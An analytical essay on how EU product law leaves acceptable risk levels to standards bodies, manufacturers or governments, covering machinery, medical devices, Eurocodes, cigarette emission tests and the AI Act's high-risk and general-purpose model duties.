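The Machinery Directive requires makers to design control systems so that a fault in the hardware or software does not lead to a hazardous situation. Taken literally, this would require engineers to rule out every dangerous fault, which they cannot do. ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, says more loosely in a guide for manufacturers that a machine must not present an "unacceptably high risk". Neither version sets an acceptable failure rate, and neither does machinery law's state-of-the-art clause.

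EN ISO 13849-1 is a harmonised standard for the parts of a control system that keep people safe, such as the light curtain on a power press and the circuit that stops the press. It sorts safety functions into five performance levels, from a to e, by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it stops the function from protecting people, for example if the press no longer halts when a hand breaks the light beam.

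The designer finds the required level by answering three questions, which Wieland's *Safety Guidelines Poster 2018* (2018), from a maker of safety components, sets out:

- Would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or severe, which includes death?
- Is the worker exposed to the hazard rarely and briefly, or frequently or for long periods?
- Can the worker avoid the hazard under specific conditions, or hardly at all?

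For a hand-fed press, the designer usually answers that injury would be severe, exposure frequent and escape hardly possible, which leads to level e. A function at this level may have between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. If 100,000 such machines each run 2,000 hours a year, they run 200 million hours in total and may have between 2 and 20 dangerous failures a year. The same calculation for all five levels shows how much depends on the designer's answers.

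| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures a year among 100,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 600 to 2,000 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 200 to 600 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 20 to 200 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2 to 20 |

Injuries should be less frequent than these failures, because a broken light curtain injures someone only if a hand is under the tool at the wrong moment before anyone notices the fault. The difference depends on how the machine is used and how quickly it detects its own faults.

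*Safety engineering guidelines*, published by the automation equipment maker Festo, describes the method as a way to reduce risk to "an acceptable level". But the method does not show how many injuries a year the committee considered acceptable. The committee decided that severe injury, frequent exposure and no escape call for a band ending at 10⁻⁷. It could have moved the band up or down by a factor of ten without contradicting the directive.

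The committee does not settle the level for every machine. According to CEN's official summary, *EN ISO 13849-1:2008* does not specify which safety functions a particular machine needs. Standards for particular kinds of machine often name the required performance level, and otherwise the designer works it out. If the designer judges that a worker could pull their hand away in time, the required level drops from e to d, and the band in the table rises from 2–20 failures a year to 20–200. Later editions added the probability that the hazardous event occurs, which can lower the required level by a step. Wieland left this factor off its poster because the standard gives no method for justifying the choice.

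The committee's figures are not arbitrary. The upper end of level e, 10⁻⁷ per hour, is also the Commission's limit for railway failures that could kill one person. This agreement suggests that engineers in different fields have similar ideas of what is safe enough, which is a reason to trust them. But most people have to buy the document that contains the committee's figure, whereas any citizen can read the Commission's figure in a published regulation and an official can be asked to defend it.

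### Medical devices: criteria from the manufacturer

ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, sets no maximum failure rates. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it sets itself. Two makers of infusion pumps could therefore both follow the standard correctly, even if one accepts an alarm that fails in one of 100,000 infusions and the other allows only one failure in a million.

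The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" and allowed only remaining risks that were acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. In 2012 CEN issued a new European edition of the standard, EN ISO 14971:2012. According to BSI's *EN ISO 14971:2012*, CEN left the requirements unchanged and revised only the annexes that match the standard to the directives. These now listed "content deviations", points where following the standard did not satisfy the law. In a draft paper, the notified bodies' working group treated the annexes as the Commission's own interpretation.

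BONEZONE's *How Far is “Possible” for Risk Management?*, an article in an orthopaedics trade magazine, lists seven deviations. Four concern the level of safety directly:

- The standard let manufacturers set aside negligible risks, while the directive required them to take every risk into account.
- The standard left manufacturers to decide which risks were acceptable. Under the directive, as LRQA, a certification company, summarises the annex, they had to reduce all risks as far as possible, whatever they thought of them.
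- The standard's guidance mentioned reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows for cost. The annex found no room for economic considerations in the words "as far as possible".
- The standard let manufacturers decide whether to weigh a risk against the benefits, while the directive always required it.

The other three concerned how manufacturers control risks, including whether a warning to users can count as reducing a risk. The annex in the British edition, CEN's *BS EN ISO 14971:2012* (2012), concluded that conformity was "not entirely achieved" by following the standard alone, so manufacturers had to add the directive's requirements to the process themselves.

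Notified bodies, which had to apply this reading when they examined devices, objected. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group (2017) warned that under a strict interpretation nobody would know when risk had been reduced enough for a product to go on sale, and that patients might lose access to safe and affordable devices. The maker of an infusion pump, for example, can always add another sensor or a second battery. If each addition raises the price, some hospitals will keep their old pumps for longer, and patients may be worse off. Manufacturers pay the notified bodies' fees, so the group had its own reasons to want a workable rule, but the problem was real. The phrase "as far as possible" requires risk reduction but sets no stopping point, whereas the railway regulation sets one.

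Annex I of the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 defines reducing risks as far as possible as reducing them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. A manufacturer may therefore leave out a safety feature that would make a device less useful to patients. The definition does not mention cost. In December 2019, CEN replaced the 2012 edition of EN ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Under the new edition, the manufacturer still sets the criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the law. The AI Act also requires residual risk to be judged acceptable, but gives no figure.

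A notified body can challenge a manufacturer's criteria for acceptable risk, and for high-risk implants it examines them before the device is sold. This is a stronger control than applies to most machines. But neither the law nor the standard gives a figure to compare the criteria with, so the notified body usually judges them against similar devices and published clinical data, and therefore against the state of the art.

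### Buildings: safety factors from national governments

Engineers across Europe design buildings and bridges with the Eurocodes, a set of European standards for calculating whether a structure can bear its loads. Building regulation is mostly national, and the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, notes that the level of safety of buildings "is, and remains, within the competence of the Member States". The drafters therefore left each state to set certain values, called nationally determined parameters, which include safety factors as well as data on local snow and wind.

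The drafters recommend a value for each gap. In a non-binding 2003 recommendation, the Commission asked member states to adopt these values and to depart from them only where geography, geology, climate or "specific levels of protection" made it necessary. A government that wants safer buildings can rely on the last exception. The Joint Research Centre explains that the national standards body usually publishes the chosen values in a national annex, on behalf of the competent authorities and with their agreement.

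To check that a structure will not tip over, engineers multiply the permanent loads that could overturn it by one of these values, so a larger value leaves more margin. According to Tekla's *Nationally Determined Parameters (Eurocode)*, the manual of a design program, the recommended value is 1.10. Britain and Ireland kept it, while Norway chose 1.2. Finland multiplies 1.10 by another factor that depends on how serious a collapse would be.

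A country with a higher factor may not have safer buildings, because a lower value elsewhere in the calculation may offset it. To compare countries, the Joint Research Centre calculated the reliability index produced by each state's combined choices. The index, written β, corresponds to a notional probability of failure of Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an ordinary building, EN 1990, the Eurocode on the basis of design, recommends β = 3.8 over 50 years, or about 7 failures per 100,000 structural members. For structures whose collapse would have severe consequences, such as grandstands, it recommends 4.3, or slightly under 1 per 100,000.

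The Eurocodes therefore come closer than the other cases to the division that the ministers intended in 1985, in which engineers supply the method and a public authority chooses how much safety to demand. The standards committee still has considerable influence, because a government that lacks the time or expertise to work out its own value will take the recommended one. But the government must still adopt that value for its own territory, and can change it without asking the committee.

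### Cigarettes: a limit in the law and a measurement in a standard

A precise legal limit does not always fix the level of protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/40/EU* (2014) limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide, and defines emissions as the substances released when a product is "consumed as intended". Article 4 requires laboratories to measure them using three ISO standards, which are compulsory because the directive names them.

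Under these standards, a machine smokes the cigarette. Many filters have tiny ventilation holes that let in clean air, which dilutes the smoke. The machine leaves the holes open, but smokers cover many of them with their fingers and lips. Smokers also take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine. The test therefore understates what smokers inhale, especially for cigarettes with many holes.

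In 2018 RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, tested 100 cigarette brands by the Canadian Intense method, in which the laboratory blocks the filter's ventilation holes and the machine puffs harder. Every brand's tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide levels were at least twice those the manufacturer had declared under the ISO method, and some were more than 20 times as high. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) repeats the comparison for all filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands, using WHO Intense, a similar method from the World Health Organization. Every brand exceeded the limits for tar and carbon monoxide, even after RIVM allowed for measurement uncertainty, and only three met the limit for nicotine.

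| Brand | Tar, ISO method (mg) | Tar, WHO Intense (mg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 | 17 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 | 30 |
| Texas Red House Red | 10 | 19 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 | 28 |

The choice of method changes the ranking of the brands as well as the measured amounts. In the ISO test, Karelia S crème has less than a third of the tar of Texas Red House Red. With the holes blocked, as in the WHO method, it has over 50% more. RIVM considers the WHO method closer to real smoking than the ISO test, and in 2023 it recommended writing the method into law, although no machine smokes exactly as people do and some smokers cover fewer holes than the method assumes.

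### The smokers' foundation in court

In the summer of 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations, including a hospital and the city of Amsterdam, asked the Dutch product safety authority to take filter cigarettes off the market if they exceeded the limits when smoked as intended. The authority refused, and the case reached the Court of Justice as *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022).

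On 22 February 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ISO methods were mandatory and that the legislator could validly refer to them (summarised in *Filter cigarettes*, 2022). It found that the tobacco industry's part in setting the standards at ISO did not by itself make the reference invalid. It also refused to judge the directive by the studies that the Dutch court had mentioned, because they appeared after the directive's adoption in April 2014. However, the problem already existed before then, as RIVM cites research from 2001 for the point that the ISO test understates what smokers inhale.

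The foundation benefited because the Official Journal had never published the ISO standards. The Court held that unpublished standards bind the companies that can obtain them but not the general public. If they did not bind the foundation, a national court would have to use a method suited to measuring what a cigarette emits when smoked as intended. In November 2022 the Rotterdam court found "strong indications" that filter cigarettes broke the limits, according to DutchNews' *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022), and gave the authority six weeks to start enforcing the law properly.

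The authority, the health ministry and several tobacco companies appealed, and the Dutch appeal tribunal sent further questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 21 April 2026 the Court decided that anyone who has had access to the official text of the ISO standards cannot demand a different method on the ground that the Official Journal did not publish them. The foundation had read the standards, so it lost on this point. The Court's ruling, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that people must have free access to such standards and that the EU must bear the cost. The appeal tribunal still had to give the final judgment.

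One can defend the outcome by treating the limit and the test as a pair. The legislator adopted both in the same directive, so perhaps it meant 10 milligrams as measured on an ISO machine, not 10 milligrams in a smoker's lungs. On that reading, the ISO committee did not weaken the limit, because the limit had no meaning without the test. This reading fits the wording of Article 4 but is hard to reconcile with the definition of emissions. It also means that nobody can know how much protection the legislator chose without understanding how the machine smokes.

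### Whether standards choose only the means

The Eurocodes support the claim that standards choose only the means, because their drafters left public authorities to set the safety level. For machine controls, the committee chose the failure rates because the law had none. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers set the criteria for acceptable risk. In the cigarette case, the legislator fixed the level to the milligram, but the measurement method, which looks like a technical detail, still determined how much smoke the limit allows. The claim is therefore a rule for how legislators and committees should divide the work, and each law has to be checked to see whether they followed it.

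The best reply is that this matters little as long as the legislator can correct a standard it dislikes. It can put its own figure into the law, as the Commission did for railways, or change the words that the standard interprets. In the medical device dispute, public authorities used the 2012 annexes to warn manufacturers where the standard fell short, and five years later the Parliament and the Council defined "as far as possible". The Commission can also refuse a standard the presumption of conformity, as it did for the clauses on passwords in radio equipment. On this view, a legislator that leaves a standard alone has accepted its level of safety. The Parliament and the Council rewrote machinery law in 2023, when the performance levels had been in use for well over a decade, and added no failure rate of their own.

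Their silence may well reflect satisfaction, since the standard seems to have worked tolerably, but silence is weaker than a decision. A member of the Parliament who voted for the Machinery Regulation never had to say whether 20 dangerous failures a year among 100,000 presses was too many. The member probably never saw the figure, because someone has to calculate it by multiplying the rate in the standard by the hours the machines run.

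The cigarette case shows that correction can also fail when everyone knows about the problem. Since 2014 the Commission has been able to change the measurement method without a new directive where scientific developments or internationally agreed standards make it necessary. In 2017 the Dutch health secretary asked it to introduce a more realistic method (DutchNews, 2017). The ISO methods were still in the directive when the Court ruled in April 2026. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), published by the foundation itself, concludes that only a change in the European rules can now help, and expects the Dutch government to press for one when the EU revises the tobacco directive.

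RIVM's measurements suggest why the Commission might hesitate to adopt the WHO method. Under the present limits, the change would make every filter cigarette that RIVM tested in 2023 illegal. If the legislator raised the limits to match, it would have to tell the public that a cigarette may deliver two or three times as much tar as the law now appears to permit. Under the ISO standard, the legislator has not had to make this choice.

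## High-risk AI systems: how the AI Act applies the split

The AI Act of 2024 applies the New Approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk. One group covers products, and safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under other EU laws, such as a medical device that looks for skin cancer. The other covers systems for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, including ranking job applicants, marking exams and deciding on welfare benefits. Earlier laws of this type mostly protected health and safety. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so providers and standards committees have to judge harms such as discrimination with methods that engineers developed for machinery.

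### Requirements, standards and checks in the Act

Articles 8 to 15 contain the essential requirements for the system itself. They cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers (the organisations that use the system), human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the firm to run a quality management system with written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and monitoring after sale.

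Article 40 gives the presumption of conformity to systems that follow cited harmonised standards. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications on the same grounds as under the Machinery Regulation, such as a missed deadline, and also if the standards do too little to protect fundamental rights. A provider that departs from common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

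Article 42 offers some shortcuts to compliance. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) added one in July 2026. An AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Both laws require an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and neither specifies the level.

Article 43 sets out who checks the system before sale. For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the provider can avoid examination by a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards or common specifications. For products, the procedure in the product's own law applies. For all other Annex III purposes, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body, whether or not it follows a standard. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore has less reason to follow a standard than the maker of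 a hand-fed press, who must use a notified body if it doesn't follow one.

### The Commission's requests to the standards bodies

The European Commission started the standards work before the essential requirements became law. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) was meant to prepare the technical ground for "the future AI Act". The Commission adopted the request, known as M/593, in May 2023, more than a year before the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, therefore began from a proposal that legislators were still amending.

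The standards bodies reported significant delays in September 2024, and in June 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with a request based on the final Act. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025), now listed as M/613, covers the same ten areas. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after its adoption, and CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

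In the general part, the European Commission asks for standards that include, where applicable, "objectively verifiable criteria" and that help ensure high-risk systems do not pose "unacceptable risks" to public interests. It does not say which risks are unacceptable. The two short paragraphs on risk management require the standards to cover every element of Article 9, to treat risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and to describe a process that runs throughout the system's life.

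Under the part on accuracy, the standards must ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy", which sounds like an instruction to set one, but they must do so partly by requiring providers to select, declare and validate their own metrics and levels. The standards must supply tools and metrics for particular kinds of system, to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels", only "where justified". The Commission doesn't say who defines those levels.

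The Commission could have used the request to set the level of protection that the Act leaves open, but it did not. Its Joint Research Centre had argued in 2024 that the AI standards should address risks to people rather than risks to the provider's business, and should be specific enough for others to verify. A committee can meet both conditions without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

### "Generally acknowledged state of the art"

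Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI. The Act does not define "state of the art", so the European Commission defined it for the committee, using the wording of EN 45020 and adding that the capability must be "accepted as good practice in technology". The Commission also noted that the term does not necessarily include research that is still experimental.

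These additions move the AI Act towards the lowest of the three German formulas, under which an inspector asks what practitioners regard as proven. If two laboratories have published a better test for whether a system discriminates, and it has worked in trials but few providers use it, the committee may leave it out of the standard. The definition is binding only for work on the standards, so an inspector or a court could read Article 8 more strictly, though the words "generally acknowledged" would give them little support.

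There may also be little good practice to record, and in many areas the committee has to write the standard before a consensus exists. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe AI evaluation methods as immature. Benchmarks often reward surface patterns, small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance, and the same model can give different answers to the same input.

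Unlike machinery law, the AI Act does not let a provider stop at the state of the art. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all feasible measures must still be acceptable, which makes the Act closer to medical device law. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Read literally, it excludes risks that no available design can reduce, which are the risks for which the acceptability test matters most.

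### Residual risk "judged to be acceptable"

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and reduce them through design as far as "technically feasible". The provider must then control the remaining risks and inform deployers about them. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgment or by what criteria.

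CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18228, gives the provider the task of evaluating whether the residual risks are acceptable. Its scope clause requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but the document itself "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

The draft therefore sets out a fairly detailed procedure. The provider's management must adopt a policy for setting the criteria. The draft has separate processes for the criteria on individual residual risks and on the overall residual risk, and it ranks the types of control measure. Further clauses cover test plans, testing in real conditions and the handling of information received after sale. Much of this follows the pattern of ISO 14971 for medical devices. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) adds that the draft explicitly addresses the needs of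 vulnerable people.

Article 9 also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A probabilistic threshold might be that the software wrongly rejects no more than 3 per cent of qualified applicants. Because the threshold must be defined in advance, a provider may not run the test first and then choose one that the system passes. This is useful, but the provider still chooses the threshold, and another provider of the same kind of software could choose 8 per cent.

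Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined an earlier version of these rules, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered this unworkable, for much the same reason as the notified bodies that had complained about the same words in medical device law. They preferred the Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and weighed costs against benefits. Under this approach, a provider considers the same things as a court in a negligence case: how likely and serious the harm is, what a further precaution would cost and what the activity is worth.

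The final text adopted the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but dropped its requirement that the residual risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Reasonableness is still a sensible reading, since the Act elsewhere asks for an appropriate balance between measures, and without some such limit no system would ever be finished. But a judge is better placed than a provider to apply that standard, because the judge has no stake in the result, while the provider pays for the precautions and job applicants or patients suffer the harm. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognised this problem and argued that judgments about acceptable risk need civic legitimacy, with detailed guidance from regulators and real input from the people affected, neither of which Article 9 requires.

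### Fundamental rights as risks

Suppose the software ranks equally qualified women slightly below men for technical jobs, and the provider narrows the gap without closing it. A safety engineer would next estimate how often the remaining gap will keep someone from getting an interview and how bad that is. A court applying equality law would ask whether the employer has a legitimate aim and whether the software is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. A small gap without a justification can therefore be unlawful even though a larger one with a good justification may be lawful.

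Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2024 that standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to decide what fairness requires. If these bodies merely recorded whatever consensus they found, developers would end up making the decision, and the standard would create a false sense of safety. Laux and his colleagues proposed that standards instead prescribe minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with legal authority over a particular use would have the facts they need to decide.

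JTC 21 has tried to deal with the problem in an annex to prEN 18228. The annex covers how protection varies between rights and how to set acceptability criteria for interferences with them. It is informative, which in standards language means guidance, so a provider can comply with the standard without following the annex.

Standards are useful here, and the critics overstate their case if they mean otherwise. A committee can specify how to measure a gap between groups, how much data the test needs and what the provider must record, all of which would help a court. The European Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection. But the critics are right about the last step, where someone has to decide whether the remaining gap is justified.

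Providers of applicant-ranking software weigh the competing rights themselves, but legislators can also do the weighing. They did so in the Digital Omnibus, which banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In the recitals, the Parliament and the Council named the rights on both sides, including freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explained why they considered the interference proportionate. They also said that a provider's safeguards are adequate when they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the production of such images.

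### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". In its request, the European Commission explains that accuracy here means the system's capability to perform its task. It distinguishes this from statistical accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is only one of many possible metrics.

In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) illustrate why the distinction matters with the example of an app that claimed 99.8 per cent accuracy in detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, an app that always reported healthy skin could score about as well. The invented figures below show this for 100,000 users, 200 of whom have melanoma.

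| App | Melanomas missed | Healthy people referred to a doctor | Statistical accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always reports healthy skin | 200 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Finds 80% of melanomas, wrongly flags 2% of healthy users | 40 | 1,996 | 98.0% |
| Finds 95% of melanomas, wrongly flags 10% of healthy users | 10 | 9,980 | 90.0% |

The useless app has the highest accuracy. To choose between the other two, a provider has to decide whether finding 30 more cancers justifies sending nearly 8,000 more healthy people to a doctor. Both could be the same model with a different cut-off, so the provider may make this decision about acceptable risk by choosing one software setting that looks like a technical parameter.

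Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the assessment into four choices for the provider: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what threshold to set for release. Each choice can hide a judgement about whose harm counts. For example, if a provider merges the share of melanomas found and the share of correct alarms into one score, an outsider can hardly tell how it weighed missed cancers against false alarms. A provider might also match its test data to the population by sex and by ethnicity separately but include very few black women, so that poor results for them go unnoticed.

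The threshold depends on what the app is for. If it replaces check-ups by a dermatologist, it should probably do better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level may be enough. The human benchmark is also unsettled, because a provider can choose the average doctor or the best one.

The Act does require the provider's technical documentation to list and justify the metrics, and to state the system's accuracy for the groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. An inspector can therefore reject a provider's reasons, and could easily do so for the app that never finds a melanoma. Choosing between the other two is much harder, because the Act gives no figure for how many missed cancers are too many.

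The same gap affects robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when conditions change. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that Article 15 sets no parameters, metrics or thresholds for it. The Act instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

JTC 21 has not yet filled the gap. It first planned a single standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. DIN's project description, *AI trustworthiness framework*, promised "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular fields. Horizontal requirements apply to every sector, so the plan covered a procedure and perhaps a choice of metrics, but not levels. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also expected the standard to support procedural compliance and leave the difficult choices to providers. The committee has since split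 accuracy and robustness into parts 4 and 5, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency.

### Which standards exist in late 2026

EN 18286, on quality management, is still the only harmonised standard that the Commission has cited under the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The status of the other standards comes from DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), DIN's project pages for the accuracy and robustness parts, and the catalogue entries for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

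| Subject | Document | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft of May 2026; German public enquiry ended on 11 November |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Now a separate part; not cited |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
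| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |

JTC 21 also has projects on data quality, bias and conformity assessment, none of which has led to a cited standard. When the German enquiry on risk management ended, the committee had about three and a half months before the Commission's request was due to expire. In that time it would have to work through the comments and hold a formal vote, unless it could skip the vote, so the Commission may well have to extend the request.

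CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the first standard a fundamental step towards compliance, but EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, such as its records and responsibilities, rather than the system's performance. A firm could follow it fully and still release the app that misses 40 out of 200 melanomas.

Its legal effect is also a little uncertain. Article 40 attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements for the system in Articles 8 to 15, while Article 17 is in the next section of the Act, among the provider's obligations. The Parliament and the Council wrote in the Omnibus as if the presumption covered both sections, and the Commission presumably agrees, since it would otherwise have had little reason to cite the standard. But the Omnibus did not amend the sentence in Article 40 that creates the presumption.

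### The delay to the high-risk duties

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union's main reasons, given in the recitals, were that standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

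Postponing the law because standards are missing seems inconsistent with the 1985 drafting test, under which essential requirements must be workable without standards. If Articles 9 to 15 passed that test, missing standards would be an inconvenience rather than a reason for delay. The recital can be read more mildly, since it refers to higher costs and not to compliance being impossible. Any new law is also hard to enforce without authorities. Even so, the legislators treated the standards as something providers could not easily do without.

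In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start once it decided that enough support for compliance, such as standards, was available, with the later dates as a backstop. The Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy will therefore apply in December 2027 even if the accuracy standard is unfinished. Systems already on the market by then can largely stay there unless their design changes significantly.

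The Omnibus also put machinery under a separate procedure. The Commission must add requirements for AI in machines to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a form of law that the Parliament or the Council can block but not amend. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission will therefore write the essential requirements for presses with AI safety systems, though it has to follow those in the AI Act.

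### How far this is ordinary product law

Defenders of the AI Act's design can point out that manufacturers of infusion pumps also set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and that machinery law contains no failure rate either. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a legal requirement remains a general principle until a standard breaks it down into tasks, records and checks. They also think a general standard cannot set meaningful thresholds, because an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Bisconti is involved in the standards work himself, and StandICT.eu lists him as a chair for the transparency standard.

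The AI Act's procedure resembles the one for medical devices, but the checks around it are less similar. A notified body reviews high-risk implants, and the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit. With applicant-ranking software, nobody outside the firm that makes it examines the product before sale, there is little agreed evidence to compare it with, and most of the benefit goes to the employer rather than the applicant.

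Bisconti and Galisai propose two layers of standards. General standards would define the tests and the records but leave the figures to standards for particular fields. A standard for clinical decisions might set the minimum share of diseased patients that a system must detect and the minimum share of healthy patients it must clear. Where nobody knows the right threshold yet, providers could release a system in stages and watch for harm. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a similar structure for robustness, with a shared repository that providers could update as methods improve.

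Setting different thresholds for different uses avoids the problem raised by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who claim that uniform thresholds cannot work for such varied systems. The Commission's request permits standards for specific sectors, and for specific uses in biometrics. Writing them would require more experts and more time, and the committee is already more than a year late.

The layers would not by themselves return decisions about the level of protection to a public authority, since a committee for clinical software is still a standards committee. Public authorities could fill the gaps themselves, as national governments do with the Eurocodes. For AI systems, the Commission could do this through common specifications under Article 41. That article's condition of a missed deadline has been met since September 2025, but the recitals of the Omnibus, passed in July 2026, still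 listed common specifications among the things not yet available.

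## Catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI: who fills in the thresholds

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can be used for many different tasks. The chapter's strictest duties, which apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", are the Act's main protection against catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or harm on a comparable scale. These duties follow the New Approach only in part, because the legislator stated the objective, as it does for machines and toys, but no standards body is working out how to meet it.

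### A threshold for models but none for risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that other firms build on the model. A wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospital computers would qualify, and so might a widespread invasion of privacy. Systemic risk is therefore much broader than catastrophic risk, and providers have the same legal duties for both.

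High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because the category is relative, a model at the forefront in 2025 could in principle drop out of it once others overtake it, even though it would help an attacker as much as before.

The legislator did set one number. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the amended text, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about eleven and a half days to reach that total. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes this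 necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which here refers to how powerful models have become, not how well providers protect the public.

The compute threshold is about as easy to check as the limit on lead in toys. Unlike a toy above the lead limit, a model above 10²⁵ operations may still go on sale, but its provider has more duties.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a reference copy of the provision, lists four of them. The provider must:

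- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

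None of these duties sets a level of acceptable risk, and the word "acceptable" does not appear in Article 55. By contrast, Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from high-risk systems be judged acceptable. Article 55 requires mitigation but does not define how much is enough, and it does not expressly forbid a provider to release a model when mitigation has failed. Based on this text alone, an official could act against a provider that had made no assessment, but would struggle to show that a careful provider had left too much risk.

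### The instruments that could supply the detail

Article 55 gives providers several ways to show that they comply, and other parts of the Act allow the Commission to write the details itself.

| Instrument | Author | Effect for a provider that follows it | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appointed | May rely on it to demonstrate compliance | In use since August 2025 |
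| Harmonised standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI | Presumption of conformity | Not requested |
| Common specification (Article 41) | Commission | Presumption of conformity | Possible only after a request for a standard |
| Common rules (Article 56) | Commission | Has to apply them | Possible only if the Code is late or inadequate |
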